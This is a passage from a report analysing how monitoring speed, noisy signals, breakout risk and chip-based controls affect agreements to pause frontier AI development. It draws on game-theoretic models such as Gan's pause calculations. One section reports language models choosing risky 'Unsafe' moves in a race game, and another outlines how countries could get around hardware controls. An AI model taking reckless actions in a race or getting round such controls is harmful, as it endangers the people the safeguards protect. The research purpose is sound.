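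But a rival learns less from a stop that the other developer can reverse. The rival may stop too, only to find that the first developer has resumed. Fudenberg and Koh leave restarting to future work, because firms that could restart would have to sustain their restraint over time. In Gan's model, the ability to restart helps sustain an agreement, since verified mutual restraint works only if each side believes the other would resume after a violation. Faster detection has a simpler effect in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, because firms there detect a violation of restraint instead of a permanent stop.

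With perfect monitoring, the argument for the ceiling extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it and follow. The results on delay and trust cover only two firms. With more, the danger ends only if all of them are willing to stop. If a developer has four rivals and thinks each has an independent 60 percent chance of stopping, the chance that all four stop is about 13 percent. A group of fairly trustworthy developers could therefore have as little reason to stop as two that hardly trust each other.

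Signals in the model are accurate, but real ones can mislead. A developer might see a rival's data centre go quiet and conclude that the rival had stopped, when it had only moved the work elsewhere. Such errors would make it less worthwhile to wait for confirmation, but they would also make it riskier to stop because a rival appears to have stopped. The overall effect on the harmful range isn't obvious.

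The main result doesn't seem to depend on the lag being random. If news always took the same time to arrive, then at odds of 0.09, stopping together would require a lag of at least about 1.4, and stopping first would require a lag of at most about 0.4. Lags between these values would still allow neither, though this gap covers shorter lags than it does when the lag is random.

The paper also assumes that the danger ends when development stops. If the danger instead persisted at the level the technology had reached, stopping would only keep it from growing. Fudenberg and Koh analyse this case with perfect monitoring and find a different ceiling. In the market-share example with γ at 1, the formula for this ceiling places no limit on the race. Developers that expect their existing systems to remain dangerous therefore have less reason to stop, however well they can monitor each other.

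In the model, trust between developers doesn't depend on detection speed, but in practice the two are probably connected. A developer that admits inspectors and lets them report quickly gives its rivals some evidence that it is willing to stop, since a developer determined to race would have more to lose by agreeing. If monitoring raises trust as well as speed, developers may avoid the range of speeds where faster detection is harmful. Monitoring by satellites or spies doesn't require consent, so it would speed up detection without providing this evidence.

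### Setting a date or going first

Developers that want to stop therefore need different things from monitoring depending on how they plan to stop. If they all agree to stop on a fixed date, each may keep training slightly past it to see whether the others stop. An agreement could make this harder by having an outside party cut off the computing power for large training runs everywhere at the same moment, or by penalising any developer still training after the deadline, even if it stops soon afterwards. Inspectors could also withhold their findings until a set time after the deadline, so that no developer gets quick confirmation by waiting. Withholding findings follows from the model but would be risky in practice, because the delay would also help a developer that meant to cheat.

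The date is useful because racing forever remains an equilibrium in the range where stopping together works. Two developers who are willing to stop may keep racing because neither knows when the other expects to stop. In the paper's constant-hazard example, any date would do if both developers know it, but an earlier date means less time in danger.

A developer that stops first wants its rivals to find out as soon as possible. It could invite inspectors beforehand, so they can confirm the stop the same day, and make the stop hard to reverse. It also needs good reason to think the others are willing to follow. In the paper's example, raising trust from 8 to 12 percent would close the gap at any detection speed, whereas moderately faster detection could leave two willing firms with no way to stop.

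## When quick but noisy or revealing information weakens restraint

Faster information can also weaken restraint when nobody is waiting for a rival to stop. If the information is unreliable, developers that react quickly may punish a rival that kept its word. If it is accurate, a developer may learn that the race is close and cut safety work to win. More accurate monitoring would reduce false alarms but could also make developers more aware of how close their rivals are.

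### Reacting to every signal

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991), the classic analysis of noise, compares three changes to a long-running partnership: the partners become more patient, they can change their behaviour more often, or they receive reports sooner. The three changes are equivalent if the partners can see each other's actions perfectly. If they see only noisy evidence, patience still makes cooperation easier, but when interest rates are low, changing behaviour more often or receiving reports sooner makes it harder.

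An agreement deters cheating only if bad reports have consequences, and some bad reports will be about honest partners. A single day's report is weak evidence, so partners who judge each other daily have to punish honest behavior on many days to deter cheating on a few. Reports covering a longer period are stronger evidence, so deterrence requires fewer mistaken punishments.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. As in the earlier lag condition, a developer earns 3 a month under restraint, 5 while cheating and 1 in a race, and discounts at 10 percent a month. Permanent restraint is therefore worth 30 and a permanent race 10. Inspectors measure electricity use at the developer's data centres. The readings vary from day to day for innocent reasons, and secret training raises their average by half the daily standard deviation. If the readings set off an alarm, a permanent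 race begins.

Under daily review, an alarm set at three standard deviations above normal is just enough to deter the developer from cheating for even one day. Under quarterly review, the inspectors add up 90 days of readings and show them to nobody until the quarter ends. An alarm set at 1.6 standard deviations of the quarterly total is then enough to deter cheating.

| | Daily review | Quarterly review |
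|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm within a year | 39% | 20% |
| Chance of catching a developer that cheats for a whole quarter | 43% | over 99% |
| Value of the agreement to an honest developer | 24.2 | 27.3 |

Quarterly review is better here on every measure except speed. If the signal is weaker, so that secret training raises the readings by only 0.3 standard deviations, no daily alarm level deters cheating. A quarterly review still can, and the agreement is then worth about 25. But waiting longer doesn't always help. With the original signal, an annual review would fail at any alarm level, because a developer that cheated a little in January would discount the punishment too heavily to be deterred.

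Daily inspectors could keep a running total instead of judging each day separately, but this would work only if they kept the total from the developer. Suppose the developer has complied for two months and is thinking of cheating in the third. If it can't see the readings, cheating carries about a 49 percent chance of an alarm. If it can see that the total so far is one standard deviation below normal, the chance is only about 7 percent, and cheating is worthwhile. The harm in this example comes from telling the developer the total too soon, or from acting on each reading as it arrives, rather than from collecting readings quickly.

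### Good news and bad news

How long to wait also depends on whether the signals are bad news, which arrives more often when someone cheats, or good news, which arrives more often when everyone complies.

A leak about a hidden data centre is bad news, in the sense that it is more likely when a developer is cheating. Suppose leaks appear about once every two months if a developer is cheating, and false leaks about once every 50 months if it is honest. A single leak is then strong evidence of cheating, and developers can respond to it at once. With the payoffs above, an agreement enforced this way is worth about 26.7, and cheating for even a day lowers a developer's expected payoff.

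Good news might be an outside team confirming that a training cluster is idle. Suppose this happens once a month on average if the developer is complying and once every three months if it isn't. The chance of hearing nothing on a given day is 97 percent for an honest developer and 99 percent for a cheat, so a day's silence is almost no evidence of cheating. The chances of hearing nothing for three months are 5 percent and 37 percent. Silence therefore becomes informative only after a long wait, and developers that reacted to it daily would punish each other almost immediately.

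Evidence of a pause is often good news of this kind, since someone has to keep confirming the pause. Evidence of a secret advance is more likely to be bad news. An agreement could therefore require an urgent response to a discovered training run but allow months of missing confirmations before counting them as a violation.

### When noise makes cooperation impossible

*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) gives a stronger result for two firms trying to keep prices high. The firms can't sustain any collusion if they sell identical goods, compete by choosing how much to produce, receive noisy information continuously without sudden events, and can respond to it quickly. This holds even if they use unequal arrangements or side payments.

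Earlier economists had been more optimistic about cartels. Sannikov and Skrzypacz credit Edward Green and Robert Porter with showing in 1984 that firms can deter cheating by sometimes letting price wars break out. A low price might mean that a rival secretly raised output or only that demand was weak, but the firms have to respond either way. Very quick responses make this problem worse because each one relies on very little new information.

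The airlines and Friedman and Oprea's students avoided this problem because they could see each other's fares or choices directly. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had players repeatedly choose how much to produce while seeing only noisy prices. They varied how long players had to wait before changing output. Theory predicted that some flexibility would help collusion but too much would hurt it. In the experiment, the advantage of reacting quickly disappeared.

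The impossibility result seems a poor fit for AI developers, though. A market price reflects everyone's output, so it can't show which firm cheated, but inspectors can examine each developer separately. Some of the most useful evidence about AI would also arrive suddenly, such as a whistleblower's report or the discovery of an undeclared data centre. The result is more relevant to agreements that rely on rough, continuous measures, such as satellite estimates of power use or the general pace of progress in a rival's products.

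### Limiting the damage from false alarms

Agreements can sometimes survive noisy information. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, give conditions under which sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that leaves each of them better off than they could guarantee for themselves. The main condition is that players can use the evidence to distinguish one side's cheating from the other's. If two developers share a single signal that looks the same whichever of them cheats, they can only punish both. If the signals differ, they can shift benefits from the likely cheat to the other developer, which wastes much less than punishing both.

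The theorem describes what very patient players can achieve, so it is more reassuring about governments than about companies that need to raise money next year. It doesn't contradict Abreu and colleagues, who agree that patience helps but warn about shortening the reporting lag while everything else stays the same.

More accurate signals also reduce the value of waiting, so the case for batching is strongest where monitoring is poor. If secret training raised the electricity readings by five standard deviations instead of half of one, a daily alarm would catch nearly every cheat within a day and would rarely be wrong.

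The example also assumes that an alarm leads straight to a race. If it led instead to an inspection that established whether the developer was cheating, the parties could set the daily alarm at two standard deviations. An honest developer would face an unnecessary inspection about every six weeks, and a developer that started cheating would set off an alarm after about 15 days on average. The unnecessary inspections would be tolerable, provided that inspections are cheap, quick and accurate. Fast but noisy monitoring is much less dangerous if it is used only to decide where to inspect next.

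### Knowing how close the race is

Accurate information can cause a different problem. The 2016 paper *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.2, its AI has a 20 percent chance of being safe and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's safe win at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is no better for the team than a disaster.

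The model compares teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. In the last case, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to take more risk and overtake it. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80 percent when the lead is 0.2 and 10 percent when it is 0.9.

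The next table shows the average chance of disaster for two teams. When the range of capability is wider, skill matters more in the race relative to cutting corners.

| Range of capability | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

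In all three cases, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. Without that knowledge, a team gains little by cutting corners, because it might have won anyway. Once teams know their own capability, the weaker ones take more risk to compensate.

But a real developer already knows a good deal about its own models, so a monitoring policy mostly affects whether it also learns about its rival's. In the table, learning about the rival's models raises the danger in one case, lowers it in another and makes no difference in the third. The effect also depends on what the teams learn, because a leader can be more careful if it finds that the gap is wide but takes more risk if it finds that the gap is narrow.

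The race happens only once in this model, so nobody can make an agreement or punish a violation. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, argue that models of this kind leave out the main benefit of information. When rivals meet repeatedly, each can make its restraint depend on the other's, but only if it has some idea of what the other is doing. The warning from *Racing to the Precipice* is therefore most relevant to rivals that have no agreement, or that expect the race to end before they could enforce one.

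### People and language models in a race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests how people behave when they can see whether they are ahead or behind. The researchers paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but might then lose everything. That risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. After each round, the players saw each other's choices, earnings, risk and progress.

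Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

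They then looked for other patterns and found that, among players who had just chosen Safe, those whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 83 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe next. That is equivalent to a 65 percent chance instead of 50. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind went with about 34 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe, equivalent to a 57 percent chance instead of 50. A player who chooses Safe against an Unsafe opponent takes two rounds to fall a full step behind.

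The finding about falling behind gave the paper its title, but it is the weaker of the two. It is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another that leaves out the player's first choice. The pattern reverses after a player's own Unsafe choice, with players who were further ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that ignores these combinations, players were no more likely to take risks when behind. The researchers also warn that these associations may not be causal, because earlier choices affect both a player's position and their later choices.

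The experiment can't show whether hiding the players' positions would have made them more careful, because everyone saw those positions. Also, only the winner could suffer a setback, so a trailing player's risks couldn't hurt the other player, and could hurt the trailing player only if they caught up. In a race that could end in a shared catastrophe, falling behind might have less effect on risk-taking. The response to an opponent's Unsafe choice is better supported. It implies that detecting a rival's recklessness can spread it, but also that visible caution can spread.

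Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rates for the seven models they compared with people ranged from 17 to 83 percent, and Claude Opus 5's rate was 33 percent. The human players differed a lot from one another, while most of the models played in a few set ways.

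In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, which resembles the human pattern. When the prompt described its executive as keen on risk, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time regardless of its position. In the models tested on the full range of such descriptions, going from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

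It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but could reconstruct the state of the race only 37 percent. They didn't report the same test for the seven models above. The results are poor evidence about how rivals respond to information, though they suggest that an AI agent advising a developer in a race might be as careful or reckless as its instructions.

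### Sharing the knowledge itself

If learning about a rival's lead makes developers take risks, one way to reduce this effect is to make the lead matter less. The leader can do this by sharing some of its discoveries instead of only reporting that it has made them.

Stafford and Trager's preliminary model has a leader and a laggard, each trying to reach a breakthrough that gives the winner a lasting advantage. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both. Under their proposed deal, the laggard stops its own research, and whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the race begins again. The laggard gets technology without having to develop it, the leader is sure of reaching the breakthrough first, and there are fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

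The deal may be possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning, and a leader three or more ahead sees no need to share. They agree only when the gap is two. Higher stakes can also make agreement easier. If the breakthrough is worth less, the leader in this example won't share at any gap, because it has less to lose from a race.

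Paying the laggard to stay out of the race may fail in cases where sharing works. As the gap grew, the leader would have less reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresaw this would race while it still could. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise.

The deal can also survive with very poor monitoring. If the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, the laggard may still prefer to comply when the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely or costly, because it receives the leader's discoveries anyway. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand one over on a fixed schedule. This second kind of deal sometimes collapses by bad luck, because a leader that has discovered nothing for a while may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating. Stafford and Trager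 find both kinds of deal for only some parameter values.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers fuller sharing, in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. In his model, three labs race through the period in which AI takes over AI research. Each month of delay lowers the danger, but a racing lab accepts the delay only if the cumulative hazard falls by at least 0.083. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of this, and another 0.005 arises because the lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds to the industry. The remaining 0.075 comes from the chance to take the commercial prize from its rivals.

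Publishing everything immediately removes both larger parts. No lab can get ahead, so speed doesn't help it win the prize. Each lab's research also moves the whole industry forward, so a lab weighs all the added danger against all the time saved. The required fall shrinks to 0.0025, the same as under a common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint profits.

| Gan's scenario | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
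|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, or complete and immediate publication | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 percent figure is an assumption from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan presents the calibration as illustrative. The order of the rows is more informative than the exact figures and suggests that most of the pressure comes from what a lab can win by being first, which monitoring alone doesn't change.

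Gan identifies three problems with publication in practice. First, labs may publish late, and each has a head start until it publishes. In his calibration, a month's head start raises a lab's odds of beating a given rival by about 8 percent, and a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5. Second, labs may keep some research private. Third, foreign competitors can read what the others publish. Monitoring how much computing power a lab uses for safety avoids the third problem, but it doesn't stop the lab from getting ahead.

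Partial sharing could even backfire. In *Racing to the Precipice*, two teams give up safety altogether when they know they are equally capable and can still pull ahead by cutting corners. A leader that shared its current models but kept its next discoveries secret would put both sides in roughly that position. Stafford and Trager's deal avoids this by preserving the gap while the laggard stays out of the race, and Gan's deal does so by sharing every later discovery as well.

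## The view that time to respond matters more than time to detect

In January 1961, when the debate over a nuclear test ban centred on how to detect secret tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that a government tempted to cheat considers what other governments will do after they catch it. If it thinks it can talk them out of responding, evade their response or live with it, even near-certain detection won't deter it.

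Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had listed the possible responses a year earlier. World opinion might turn against the violator. The injured country might react politically, take military steps to restore the position it would have had without the agreement, or go further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts why Iklé expected little from the milder responses. Sanctions would influence cautious violators more than adventurous ones, the injured country might not want to risk other policies over a violation that had already succeeded, and world opinion would fade because people forget.

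Iklé also doubted that restoring the old military position would deter anyone. A country that cheats gains if it escapes detection, and if caught is no worse off than if it had never signed. Iklé described this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He thought the injured country had to threaten something worse, such as a military build-up that left the violator weaker than before. To make that threat believable, the injured country had to show that it was ready to spend more on defence and accept a more dangerous competition. Iklé was pessimistic about whether governments would do this.

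### Breakout and the missing next round

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument about AI in 2024. In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, he calls a safety treaty between the United States and China "fanciful" because breakout would be too easy. The arms agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so a secret crash programme to build more couldn't have overwhelmed the other side. An agreement to hold no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because a few hidden bombs would be decisive. Aschenbrenner thinks a pause in AI would resemble such a ban. If a few months' lead gave one side a decisive advantage, each would be tempted to start a crash programme and would fear that the other already had.

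A decisive advantage also removes the later rounds in which others could punish a developer for cheating. The case for faster detection relies on repeated games that continue indefinitely, so a developer that cheats now is punished later. If a race can have a permanent winner, a developer that wins before the others respond avoids the punishment, however severe it would have been.

The earlier lag condition can include the chance that a cheat wins the race outright. In its first example, an agreement survives if others respond within 6.9 months. If each month of secret work also carries about a 5 percent chance of winning outright, and winning is worth 100 compared with 30 for keeping the agreement, the others have to respond within about 2.9 months. The chance of an outright win therefore makes the deadline much shorter, but it rules out an agreement only if a cheat can win before anyone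 can respond.

Aschenbrenner doesn't estimate how long a breakout would take or how soon others would notice it. He expects the largest future training clusters to need about 100 gigawatts of power, and a government could hardly begin building one in secret. It could more easily switch existing data centres from permitted work to forbidden training. The danger therefore depends on how much computing power a cheat has when it starts, which is the main variable in Gan's model.

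### What monitoring has to achieve

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out how much monitoring a pause between two countries needs when a response takes time. One country leads and the other follows. They first agree on how intensively to monitor each other, and each pays for it. Each then decides whether to keep the pause or advance in secret. If only one advances, the other may receive a finding and can then restart its own programme. If no finding arrives within the response window, the cheat gets the full benefit of its breakout.

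Before monitoring costs, the payoffs are the same as in the first table of this report: each country gets C = 2.5 if both pause, T = 3.2 if it advances and the other does not respond, R = 1.0 in an open race, and S = 0.6 if it stays paused while the other advances.

A country must first be willing to respond. Once it learns of the cheating, the agreement has already failed, and it can race for a payoff of 1.0 or wait for a payoff of 0.6. Racing recovers a half share of strategic control, which is worth 1.2 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe. From that, the country must subtract 0.6 for extra development and 0.2 for the extra danger to everything else it values. Its threat to race is therefore credible in this example. But if it thought a two-sided race carried more than about a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, instead of 40 percent, it would prefer to wait, and a rival that knew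 this could cheat openly.

Suppose the threat is credible. If findings arrive at a rate of m a month and the response window is w months, a cheat escapes a timely finding with probability e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

m ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R))/w.

The logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. With a window of 12 months, the countries need at least 0.0319 findings a month, or one about every 31 months on average. At that rate, the chance of a finding within the window is only 32 percent. That is enough because a country that cheats risks losing 1.5 (the difference between the pause and the race) to gain 0.7. Cheating yields 3.2 with a probability of 68 percent and 1.0 otherwise, an average of 2.5, which is the same as complying.

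The pause must also leave each country better off than a race would. Gan subtracts 27 times the monthly rate of findings from each country's payoff. Since a pause is otherwise worth 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.0556, findings a month. The pause is possible at the start because the required rate of 0.0319 is below this ceiling.

The deterrence condition depends on the product of the detection rate and the response window, so doubling either has the same effect. Response time has a special role only because it uses up part of the window. If a follower needs 8.6 months to catch up and the leader needs two months to restart, the leader has to receive the finding within 6.6 months, and the required detection rate rises by 30 percent. If restarting took nine months, the follower would catch up before the leader could restart, even if detection were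 immediate.

Gan's response is purely restorative in Iklé's sense, because a cheat that is caught in time gets the same 1.0 it would have got without an agreement. A harsher response would need less monitoring. If a caught cheat got 0 instead, a 22 percent chance of timely detection would be enough. But the injured country would have to want to carry out the punishment, and the harshest options could be extremely dangerous. Aschenbrenner expects countries in a close race to be tempted to disable each other's computing clusters before one side gains a permanent lead.

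### Why the window shrinks during a pause

In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader but needs 12 months to catch up after the leader stops. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. That knowledge runs out as the gap closes, and the follower has to finish with its own research, which is much slower.

In the model, both countries keep adding chips while they pause. Computing power doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every year because of diminishing returns. A follower that starts cheating later has more computing power to close the same gap. The next table shows how the window shrinks if the leader can restart immediately. An open race is worth 1.0 to each country.

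| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Findings a month needed | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months of the pause, the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months and the required monitoring reaches the ceiling of 0.0556. Beyond that point, inspectors could still deter cheating, but paying for them would leave both countries worse off than racing. The visible gap between the countries is the same as on the first day, so a government that judged its safety by its lead would miss the change.

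A fixed inspection standard can fail in the same way. Inspectors who take ten months to uncover a secret programme would be fast enough if it began at the start of the pause. If it began a year later, they would report it more than a month after the follower had overtaken the leader.

Gan's variations show what moves the date. Each row changes one assumption.

| Change | Last month in which the pause can hold |
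|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot start |

The planned pause lasts 36 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could hold until month 31.8, and after that a new secret programme couldn't catch up before the scheduled restart. By the same reasoning, a pause of about 25 months could hold throughout even at the original cost, because by the time monitoring became too expensive, a new secret programme couldn't catch up before the restart. This assumes that the follower gains nothing by narrowing the gap without closing it.

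A shorter pause may give up little safety. In Gan's simulations, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent in a race, 27 percent after a 12-month joint pause, 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36, so most of the reduction comes in the first two years. But these figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries' programmes. If the other country's programme remains dangerous until it finishes too, the chance is 79 percent even after a 24-month pause.

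A pause lasts longer if the agreement requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, because this makes the pause more valuable. The follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's rate, and requiring it to keep up cuts the simulated risk over a 36-month pause by about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the payoff table, which raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both countries will pay more to prevent it. Inspectors would also have to check the safety work, but the pause would still last longer than it would without the requirement if this raised monitoring costs by less than about 27 percent.

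A leader can also lengthen its window by protecting its research. Halving the rate at which its knowledge reaches the follower raises the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

### How much depends on the chosen numbers

The 18.9-month figure depends on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration. The time limit can disappear entirely if advancing alone is more dangerous, as in this report's second table, because a country that trusts its rival to pause then doesn't need to be deterred from advancing.

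The agreement is harder to sustain when Gan uses the catastrophe risks from his own simulations. If a race carries an 80 percent risk, the leader would rather tolerate a breakout than respond to it. The leader's threat to respond becomes credible only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made racing less deadly, and monitoring becomes too expensive after 10.4 months. If Gan assumes a milder technology, with a 28 percent risk in a race, the threat is credible at once, but the countries gain so little from pausing that they stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. Fudenberg and Koh found that a higher hazard favours pacing, but in Gan's model it can also discourage retaliation, because a second country joining the race adds a lot of danger.

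Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. The follower wins its prize by passing the leader's frozen level, even if the leader later overtakes it. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes a leader that stays paused for all 36 months. The leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If only that milestone mattered, the follower's breakout would fail even if nobody responded. A temporary lead is decisive only if the follower can use it in time, for example to disable the leader's programme.

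An article in War on the Rocks considers an agreement between Washington and Beijing on limited monitoring, which would warn each of the other's advances without capping either side's capability. According to the article, this is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead would last.

Near equals usually have less time to respond to each other. A rival six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring that rival would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the pause couldn't begin unless monitoring became cheaper. Even in the main example, Gan assumes that the leader's threat takes 12 months to become decisive. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the pause can last only 12.4 months.

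Racing also remains an equilibrium after both countries have signed. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country certain that the other will comply does no better by complying than by cheating, so the slightest doubt makes cheating more attractive. With more monitoring, complying can be the better choice despite some doubt. At 0.045 findings a month, a country at the start of the pause does best to comply if it thinks its rival is more than about 52 percent likely to comply. The pause would still be worth about 1.29 to each country after costs, so monitoring above the minimum seems worth paying for.

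A government might also refuse to rely on a system that would miss most breakouts. The minimum deters a rival that weighs the odds as Gan's countries do, but if the rival cheats anyway, it has a 68 percent chance of succeeding. Reducing that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 findings a month, nearly three and a half times what either country would pay for.

### Applying the test to Plan A

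Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would stop frontier development in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. They would declare and inspect chips, confine training to audited clusters, and make their research transparent.

Gan says such a plan must pass his test but doesn't calculate a result for it. His main example would support less than a third of a five-year pause. If computing power kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold over five years, and research capacity would grow 32-fold.

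His formula illustrates the problem for two equal rivals. Suppose a breakout succeeds once it has made as much progress as a full-speed programme would have made in the first 12 months after the pause began. Four years into the pause, a secret programme could make that much progress in about one month. With Gan's payoffs, inspectors would then need to produce findings at more than 11 times the initial rate. Both countries would keep paying for monitoring only if each unit cost about 85 percent less than in his example.

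Plan A might do better than this, since confining all training to audited clusters could make secret work much easier to find. The parties could also limit the growth of computing power. That growth is the only reason the window shrinks in Gan's model, so a freeze on new chips would keep it from shrinking further. Transparent research could help inspectors but might also speed up a follower that decided to cheat. And by 2035 AI may be doing so much of the research that a few months of full-speed progress would be decisive.

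Gan suggests that a long agreement could tighten its detection standard over time or schedule an earlier restart. For Plan A, this would mean deciding in advance how quickly inspectors must be able to find a secret programme in each year of the pause, and what happens if they no longer can.

### Limits built into the chips

Governments could also try to make compliance automatic, so that the agreement depends less on anyone's willingness to respond. In *Part III* of a report series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips that carry a separate security processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, enforce agreed rules about what the chip may do, and disable the chip if someone tampered with the enclosure.

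Under a verification-only agreement, the chips would supply evidence, but governments would still have to decide how to respond to a violation, so Gan's conditions would apply in full. An agreement that also used the chips to enforce its rules would block forbidden training without anyone having to threaten a race. That would be particularly useful when a race is so dangerous that nobody would believe a threat to start one.

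Enforcement could also lengthen the response window, because a cheat could use only the chips that it had hidden or broken into. Under Gan's formula for a rival that learns nothing from the leader, a rival six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months if it could use all of its chips, and in about 11.4 months if it could use a tenth of them. If its hidden stock couldn't grow, it would need about 16 months, whether it started cheating on the first day or years later.

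Aarne and Petrie say a country could get around the controls by corrupting the manufacturing process, diverting chips to a secret data centre and tampering with them there, or stockpiling chips that have no security processor. They propose testing about one finished device in a thousand. A country that slipped 1,000 compromised chips past the other checks would then have a 63 percent chance of being caught, but with 100 chips the chance would be under 10 percent. The controls are therefore better suited to stopping large training runs than violations that need few compromised chips, such as copying a powerful model out of the system, which might take only one.

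The countries would also have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie doubt that today's commercial security chips are good enough and suggest an international design project. If the countries couldn't work together, each bloc could supply its own processor, and a chip would run only if both processors agreed. Besides the risk of cheating, a hidden flaw might let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

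Even this system depends on a response, because Aarne and Petrie assume that governments can deter detectable attacks on the chips by retaliating in some way. Iklé's question therefore still applies, but it arises earlier. Inspectors may find a tampered batch or an undeclared stockpile before any forbidden training has begun, leaving the whole response window available.

But if the controls failed everywhere at once, the result could be worse than under ordinary inspection. Countries that trusted the chips might let computing power grow freely during the pause. On Gan's figures, a rival six months behind with the leader's computing power would catch up in about 1.2 months if it found a way to unlock all its chips after two years. An agreement that relied on enforcement would therefore still need inspectors, a limit on the total number of chips, and a response governments could carry out within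 weeks.

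## The security cost of being monitored

Gan's payoffs include the money and staff that monitoring requires. But inspectors also learn things that a rival could use. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that its rival gains an advantage in a war or an arms race.

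Gan leaves the security cost of being monitored out of his game, but even a modest cost would matter. Suppose each renewal of the agreement exposed information worth 0.3 to each country, whatever happened afterwards. In his main example, the countries would then stop renewing after about 12 months instead of 18.9, because by then the pause is worth only 0.3 more than a race.

### How much openness a deal can bear

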